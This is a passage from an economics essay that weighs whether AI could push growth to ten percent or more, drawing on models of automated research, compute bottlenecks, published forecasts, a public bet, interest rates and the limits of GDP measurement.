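Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies this reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. In his model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks it doesn't perform hold back the others.

Researchers' pay makes up about two thirds of research spending. If the elasticity is 0.5 and all the other inputs became infinitely productive, a laboratory could spend its whole budget on people. It would have 1.5 times as many, and progress would be 1.5², or 2.25, times as fast. But the other inputs include buildings, microscopes and telescopes. If AI did only half of the other inputs' tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

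AI could speed up research much more by replacing people. If it also took over half of the human tasks, and every machine, including telescopes, were infinitely productive, progress would be nine times as fast. Idea growth would at first rise from 1 to 9 percent a year. But if physical inputs such as telescopes made up a third of today's costs and didn't improve, AI would have to do all the human work for free to achieve the same speedup.

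The assumed elasticity makes a large difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar labour share, 70 percent, but its equation implies an elasticity of 1, so 10,000 times as much thinking raises research effort about 630-fold, even with no extra equipment. With an elasticity of 0.5, the increase would be only 3.3-fold, or about 11-fold if laboratories spent the money they saved on more equipment.

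The evidence favours an elasticity below 1. Benjamin Jones cites a study he co-wrote, which found a typical elasticity of about 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study compared teams with different members, so its result may not apply to machines. But computers have sped up research much less than calculation, which also suggests a low elasticity.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as having two effects: it makes AI more productive at the tasks it can already do, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters more in the long run if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, because extra AI work on the same tasks soon adds little. Suppose γ for software is 1, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the number of human researchers stays the same. Each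 doubling of efficiency would then have to shrink the human-only share of AI research by about 29 percent to keep software progress from slowing.

### Whether AI research needs more computing power

AI research may be easier to automate than most research, but testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. If good judgement can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would mostly wait for results.

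Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They collected data on staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is high.

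Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power. But experiments on larger models also take more computing power. When they instead count how many experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

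If the elasticity is above 1, AI could accelerate its own progress with a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, that would happen only if proportional improvements got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments in the second model constant, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

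Researchers could also learn more from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. The estimates assume AI is no better than people at finding such shortcuts. But Claude Opus 5.5's results in Jaffe and Sherburn's test suggest that better judgement can replace some computing power, though nobody knows how much.

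### Trials, laboratories and regulation

Physical tests are harder to avoid in other fields. AlphaFold made finding a protein's structure far faster, but Benjamin Jones argues that this alone does little to speed up drug development. Researchers still have to find a compound that works and test it in cells, animals and people.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials, and AI eliminates the other four. Each drug would still take six years. But like slow adoption of new ideas, a fixed wait only delays faster growth. If laboratories could start 27 percent more trials every year, the number completed would eventually grow at the same rate.

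The number of trials that can run at once is therefore the more serious limit. Trials need patients, doctors and equipment, and the supply of patients and doctors grows slowly. Better computer models might screen out failures before trials begin, which would make each trial more valuable. But they would help less with questions that only a long trial can answer, such as whether a drug causes harm after five years.

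Governments can also keep tasks slow deliberately. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the example of laws that require human supervision of AI in hospitals and courts. They doubt that such rules would hold back growth for decades, because the gains from AI would be so large. England once banned exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines and designs abroad, and the government had abandoned the bans by the 1840s.

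That example is only partly relevant. England was trying to keep a technology from its rivals, who had strong reasons to adopt it, whereas rules about new medicines protect a country's own patients, and rich countries have enforced them for decades. Regulation probably couldn't stop AI everywhere, but it could keep some large industries slow for a long time.

### The case that slow tasks matter less

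Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to the idea that AI could raise growth in world output above 30 percent a year. They judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth. They argue that critics often identify an obstacle without calculating how much growth it would still allow.

For example, suppose AI can cheaply do nine tenths of today's tasks, and the elasticity is 0.5. If all the economy's other resources moved to the remaining tenth, output would be 100 times as large, a level that ten percent annual growth would reach in about 46 years. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would be 27 times as large, which is enough for 33 years of ten percent growth.

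They apply the same reasoning to work that people might want only other people to do. Computers play better chess than any person, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Even if a quarter of tasks were like this and the elasticity were only one third, output could rise eightfold. Land and energy also leave room for growth. Built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land.

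This is a strong reply to the claim that a few slow tasks would prevent fast growth, but it is less informative about how soon fast growth could arrive. The 100-fold gain requires a practically unlimited supply of AI for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if AI provided only nine times as much input as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The gain could also take so long that growth never got very high.

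The timing depends on how quickly AI can learn the hardest tasks. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines are plentiful, and AI takes over 1 percent of the original tasks every year. Growth would be 2 percent at first, 4 percent when half the tasks remained, 10 percent when a fifth remained, and 20 percent when a tenth remained. If AI instead took over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, as in the example of steady growth, growth would stay at 2 percent, although the two paths would look almost the same in the first few years.

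This also explains why Davidson and colleagues find that automation can overcome bottlenecks if it advances fast enough. Slow tasks hold back growth by taking up a growing share of the economy's spending, and rapid automation can remove them before that happens.

Many of the remaining tasks are physical, so automating them depends largely on robots. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware matching the computing power of a human brain cost about $15,000. They mention that an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000, although mass production could make robots much cheaper.

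We can use their model to see how much the cost of robots matters. Suppose machines can do all work, technology doesn't improve, and a tenth of all machines and other capital wears out each year. If each artificial worker costs $15,000, the economy can grow ten percent a year by saving about 13 percent of its output. If each one also needs a $100,000 robot, the economy has to save about 55 percent. A robot that worked day and night would replace more than one person, so the economy would need to save less.

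### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The most useful measurement would be how quickly the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. Benjamin Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 AI research papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI could do about 21 percent of the work in 2025. Researchers could run similar tests every year in medicine, materials and manufacturing, weighting each task by its cost, to see whether AI was taking over about 12 percent of the remaining research tasks a year. The tests would have to include laboratory work, because progress on computer-based tasks alone could be very misleading.

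Experiments could also measure the elasticity directly. A funder could give some research teams much more AI while keeping their staff and equipment the same, and give other teams more of everything. If the teams with only extra AI soon stopped making faster progress, the elasticity would be low. For AI research, companies could publish how much computing power they used for experiments each year. Those figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

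Spending data would provide a simpler test. If AI's share of research budgets grows while its price falls, then either AI easily replaces other inputs or laboratories are finding new tasks for it faster than the old ones get cheap. In either case, research effort could grow very quickly. If AI's share starts to fall while more of the budget goes to people and equipment, slow tasks are already limiting research.

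## What forecasters expect and what output data show

Few of these measurements exist yet, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and they disagree widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. By 2035, the lowest and highest forecasts differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars.

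### Who expects what

The highest growth forecasts come mostly from people who work in AI, and Amodei's 10 to 15 percent is one of the lower ones. Moll and Imas also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year.

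Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. Clark (2026) introduces the text of the lecture in *Import AI 477* by saying that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", because AI has begun to work at the frontier of science. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), he called his own GDP figure outlandish. The figure is almost certainly not an independent forecast, since it matches the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic had published a month earlier.

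*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives those scenarios in dollars. American GDP starts at about $31.0 trillion in January 2026. By January 2030 it reaches $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues, who built the model, attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

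Most economists expect much less. Moll and Imas call 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say it is not a forecast. The economist Gad Levanon expects 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey by Karger and colleagues, also asked people for forecasts that assumed extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030. They forecast GDP growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, according to results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They expected large effects on employment and wealth, with 55 percent of adults in the labour force (roughly 10 million fewer jobs) and 80 percent of wealth in the hands of the richest tenth. Much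 of the disagreement is therefore about economics, since people who accept the same assumptions about AI can still differ by a factor of three or more on growth.

The institute's analysts point to slow and uneven adoption, and to shortages of energy, chips and data centres. EconoTimes reports that economists also mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity figures. In another of the institute's surveys, about 80 percent of each group expected the world to look little different by the end of 2030.

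Official forecasts are closer to the old trend. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Moneywise describes long-range scenarios for GDP per person by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. In these, growth is 1.9 percent a year without AI and 2.1 percent in the scenario the economists consider reasonable, which would make the average American about $2,900 a year richer by 2050. Two other scenarios show a singularity, one good and one bad. All of these are illustrations by one regional bank, and the Federal Reserve's policymakers publish their own projections.

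| Forecast or scenario | Published | Period | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | Open-ended | GDP | 10–15% |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | Total GDP | 15.4% |
| Anthropic, substantial scenario | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | Total GDP | 5.4% |
| Anthropic, modest scenario | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | Total GDP | 2.4% |
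| Moll and Imas, baseline | September 2026 | Next 10–15 years | GDP | 4–5% |
| Levanon, without a recession | November 2026 | Through 2031 | Total GDP | 3–4% |
| Survey, assuming rapid AI progress | April 2026 | By 2050 | Total GDP | 3.5% |
| IMF | October 2026 | 2026 and 2027 | Total GDP | 2.3% |

Older forecasts fall in the same range as the economists' figures. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated 2.8, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025).

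### How the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent

In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks in the economy by 2030, or roughly half the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. It makes those tasks about 2.2 times as productive, and nine times out of ten it does them without a person. The stock of machines, buildings and other capital ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

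Almost none of this growth comes from research. Ideas improve by 2.02 percent in 2030 instead of 1.67 percent, which accounts for about a third of a point out of 13 points of additional growth. Korinek and colleagues think the effect of research is probably larger, given the feedback their model leaves out. The scenario as modeled, though, shows a level effect arriving very quickly. If AI stopped spreading to new tasks and getting better at old ones in 2030, most of the extra growth would disappear.

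The 15 percent is also the growth rate for the final year only. Growth from $31.0 trillion to $44.4 trillion over four years averages 9.4 percent a year, so even this scenario has an average below ten percent. The result also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. In the main version, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. The gain is 21 percent if capital is hard to expand and 43 percent if unlimited capital is available at the usual return.

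Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. They put each person's answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, and the middle half of the results ran from 3 to 10 percent. So about a quarter of the people who answered every question hold beliefs that imply growth of ten percent or more, though probably few of them would have given such a high number if asked to forecast growth. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suited it.

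### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth soon.

The first is fast automation across the whole economy. A software company can start using a new model within days, but hospitals, builders and schools have to change how they work, and many do so slowly.

Second, people must keep spending heavily on whatever becomes automated. Baumol's effect would slow growth if spending moved to messy jobs that machines can't do, scarce physical goods such as land, or services where people pay partly for human contact.

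Third, somebody has to buy the additional output, and firms have to invest in producing it. This may not happen in the extreme scenario, where workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI and owners of capital receive the entire gain. The owners could spend or reinvest it, but firms won't build factories unless they expect customers. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that demand falls in this way.

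Competition could also discourage investment if rivals overtake each new product before it earns a profit. Epoch AI's interview with Trammell gives the example of language models, where customers quickly switch whenever a competitor releases a better model.

The fourth assumption is that AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. An IMF official quoted by Kurtenbach also named cyberthreats as a danger to the financial system.

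The last assumption is that AI will cause explosive growth in technology by automating research. In a semi-endogenous model with γ at one third, this would require research effort to grow by about 27 percent a year, or AI to set off one of the feedback loops that don't depend on such growth from outside. Many people in the industry put most weight on this assumption. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as an example. Three of the five benefits in the essay come from research, in biology, neuroscience and economics, and Amodei never clearly argues that using AI throughout the economy would bring fast growth. Epoch AI thinks most of AI's economic value will instead come from automating ordinary work.

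If Epoch AI is right, the fifth condition is less necessary than Moll and Imas suggest. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from research. A surge lasting a few years depends much more on the first three conditions than on the fifth, but keeping growth at ten percent for decades takes either continued rapid progress in technology or machines that can build more of themselves.

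Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where everything is changing quickly. That seems plausible, but it isn't an argument about growth, and one could equally accuse economists of extrapolating from 150 years of 2 percent growth. Moll and Imas's better argument is that several conditions must all hold, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five independent conditions had a 70 percent chance, all five together would have a 17 percent chance. But the conditions are probably not independent, because if AI automates research, it is likely to automate other work quickly too.

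### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has also bet money on slow growth, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if American GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems as people.

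William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Two other people bet $25,000 each against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll's. EconoTimes reported that Moll would now pay $80,000 if he lost.

At four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower. The stakes rise with inflation but not with incomes, so a winner on the fast-growth side would collect the money just when everyone was becoming much richer and needed it less. Someone who thinks the chance is somewhat above 20 percent might therefore still refuse that side of the bet.

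The bet's threshold is also much higher than ten percent. If income per person grew by exactly ten percent every year from 2027 to 2033, it would almost double and Amodei's forecast would look right, but Moll would still win. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill would narrowly win in early 2030. The scenario's 15.4 percent growth rate is continuously compounded, so it equals more than 16 percent over a full year, which is just above the threshold after subtracting population growth.

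### One formula, two answers

Some of the lowest forecasts come from a simple formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two calculations side by side:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

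Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP, and that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years. That comes to 4.6 percent of the economy. AI reduces labour costs in the automated tasks by 27 percent, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of their cost, so their total cost falls by about 14 percent. A saving of that size on 4.6 percent of the economy raises TFP by 0.66 percent.

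| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those that AI takes on | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.8 (in logarithms) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 2.1 points |

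Each input differs by at most a factor of three between the first two columns, but the differences all go in the same direction and multiply to about ten. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore sensitive to its inputs, and two of them, the share of tasks AI can do and the saving on each, depend on how capable AI is. Models have improved a lot since 2024, which makes the first column look too low, although the share of tasks worth automating also depends on how quickly companies reorganise.

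The formula measures a level effect, so the extra growth ends once AI has taken over the tasks in question and costs stop falling. The MIT Stone Center warns that its annual rates apply only within the chosen period.

The formula could not produce ten percent growth for a decade with any reasonable inputs. If AI took over every task in the economy and Aghion and Bunel's other two figures stayed the same, TFP would rise by 1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 23 percent, which is about 2 points a year over ten years. Additional investment in machines might raise the effect on output to 3 points a year. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable for the large changes that very fast growth would require.

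Most importantly, Acemoglu's model leaves out faster research. It measures the gains from making today's tasks cheaper, while the semi-endogenous model describes how quickly people or machines find new technology. Estimates of the first effect, whether Acemoglu's 0.66 percent or Aghion and Bunel's, therefore don't settle whether automated research would transform growth. Acemoglu's number doesn't refute ten percent growth, though some people quote it as if it did.

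### What output data show so far

American economic growth has not clearly sped up. Total GDP grew by 2.4 percent in 2025, according to survey results quoted by Marginal Revolution, and the IMF expects 2.3 percent for 2026. Growth reached an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure covers only three months.

AI has affected these figures through spending on data centres. EconoTimes cites a report in Business Today that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That would be more than half of a typical year's growth. IMF economists think the AI boom is offsetting much of the damage from this year's rise in oil prices.

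This growth comes from buying AI equipment, not from using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for the chips inside.

If the 1.39 points do not already allow for imports, they may also greatly overstate what the United States itself produced. GDP excludes imports, and many AI chips come from abroad. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $4 billion. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

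Spending also has to keep rising as a share of GDP to keep adding to growth. If data-centre construction goes from 1 percent of GDP to 2.4 percent in a year, it adds 1.4 points to growth that year. If it then stays at 2.4 percent, it grows only as fast as the rest of the economy and no longer raises the growth rate. Adding 8 points a year in this way would use up all of GDP in little more than a decade.

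The gains from using AI should appear in productivity. In Korinek and colleagues' model, TFP grows by 1.0 percent a year without AI. With AI, its annual growth reaches 1.2 percent by 2030 in the modest scenario, 2.3 percent in the substantial one and 7.3 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario would be obvious, but the modest one would be almost impossible to detect because measured TFP growth varies by more than 0.2 points from year to year for other reasons.

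We can't yet tell from current data which of the three scenarios we are in, because almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues observe that AI has so far had muted effects on the labour market even though people use it much more. They think this is equally consistent with the effects staying small and with the very beginning of a much larger change. The absence of a productivity boom in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against ten percent growth in the 2030s, but much stronger evidence against predictions that such growth would have started by now.

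### What interest rates suggest

Investors have a financial reason to forecast growth correctly, and long-term interest rates should reflect what they expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow to invest. Lower saving and higher borrowing push up real (after-inflation) interest rates. Fear of a catastrophe from AI would have a similar effect, since people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to spend the money.

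Economists often write the link between growth and interest rates as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

where θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. A higher θ makes the difference larger.

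So if investors were confident of ten percent growth, real long-term rates should be about 8 percentage points higher than usual. No such rise seems to have happened. IMF officials described rising bond yields as a concern in October, but only as one risk among several, whereas an 8-point increase would have been a severe crisis in the bond market. Part of the rise must also have causes other than growth expectations, because bond yields include compensation for inflation, which the IMF expects to reach 4.7 percent worldwide this year, and governments are borrowing heavily.

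This is reasonable evidence that investors don't confidently expect ten percent growth, but poor evidence that they consider it impossible. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance of ten percent growth for the next 20 years and an 80 percent chance of 2 percent growth. With θ at 1, the interest rate on a 20-year bond would rise by only 0.9 points. The rise is small because a bond is most valuable to its owner if growth is slow, so the slow outcome dominates its price.

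| Chance of ten percent growth for 20 years | Rise in the real interest rate on a 20-year bond |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points |
| 100% | 8 points |

Other influences on bond markets could easily mask a 0.9-point rise in interest rates. The people on the fast-growth side of Moll's bet could therefore be right about the odds even if no such rise is visible.

The link between interest rates and growth is also uncertain when growth is near ten percent, because no large rich economy has sustained such growth during the few decades for which good data on real interest rates exist. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent in the extreme scenario. But they note that the model doesn't connect this return to the economy's growth rate, and that connecting them could raise the return substantially. Investors may also be wrong, since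 many have probably never considered how AI could affect growth over 20 years.

### What GDP can miss

AI could also improve people's lives in ways that GDP does not record, because GDP counts what people pay for. Suppose someone pays an accountant $300 a year to prepare a tax return, then switches to a free AI system that does it equally well. GDP falls by $300, at least until they spend the money on something else, even though only the accountant might be worse off. Korinek and colleagues exclude AI use at home from their scenarios because most of it lies outside GDP.

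Improvements in quality are easy to miss too. If a $100 medical consultation becomes twice as likely to find the right diagnosis, statisticians who count consultations will see no growth. They adjust for quality in some products, such as computers, but this is much harder to do for services like medicine, teaching and legal advice, where AI might help the most. Completely new products are even harder to account for, because they had no price the year before.

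The least obvious problem concerns goods that become abundant. Each good's weight in real growth depends on how much people spend on it. Suppose an economy produces 10 units of office services and 90 units of everything else, all at $1 each. AI then increases office services tenfold, to 100 units, and their price falls to 5 cents, while everything else stays the same.

At the old prices, output has risen 90 percent, from $100 to $190. At the new prices, it has risen only 5 percent, from $90.50 to $95. American statisticians avoid choosing between the two by updating the weights as prices change and linking the results. If the change happened gradually, their method would show growth of about 19 percent. A second tenfold increase on the same pattern would add only about 9 percent, because people now spend half as much on office services.

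On the podcast Epoch After Hours, Trammell concludes more generally that real GDP is a chain of year-to-year comparisons, in which the goods and their weights keep changing, rather than a quantity of anything. This matters little over a few years. But if AI made some goods a thousand times more plentiful and invented many others, a statement such as "people are ten times richer" would have no single clear meaning.

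The falling weights are mostly correct. When office services cost 5 cents a unit, an additional unit is worth only about 5 cents to buyers, so further increases should add little. But the calculation leaves out what people would have been willing to pay for the units they value most. The first hour of expert medical advice may be worth far more than its new price to someone who could never afford a doctor.

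GDP also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics, television and internet search, and economists estimated γ from growth figures that had the same gaps. Measurement would distort the comparison with the past only if the missing share grew. AI could well increase that share, because much of what it produces is cheap, free or hard to measure, and Moll and Imas agree that GDP may not capture all of its benefits. Measured growth could then stay at 4 or 5 percent while people's lives improved much faster. However, Amodei's forecast is about GDP and Moll's bet settles on the official figures, so gains that the statistics leave out would not count toward either.
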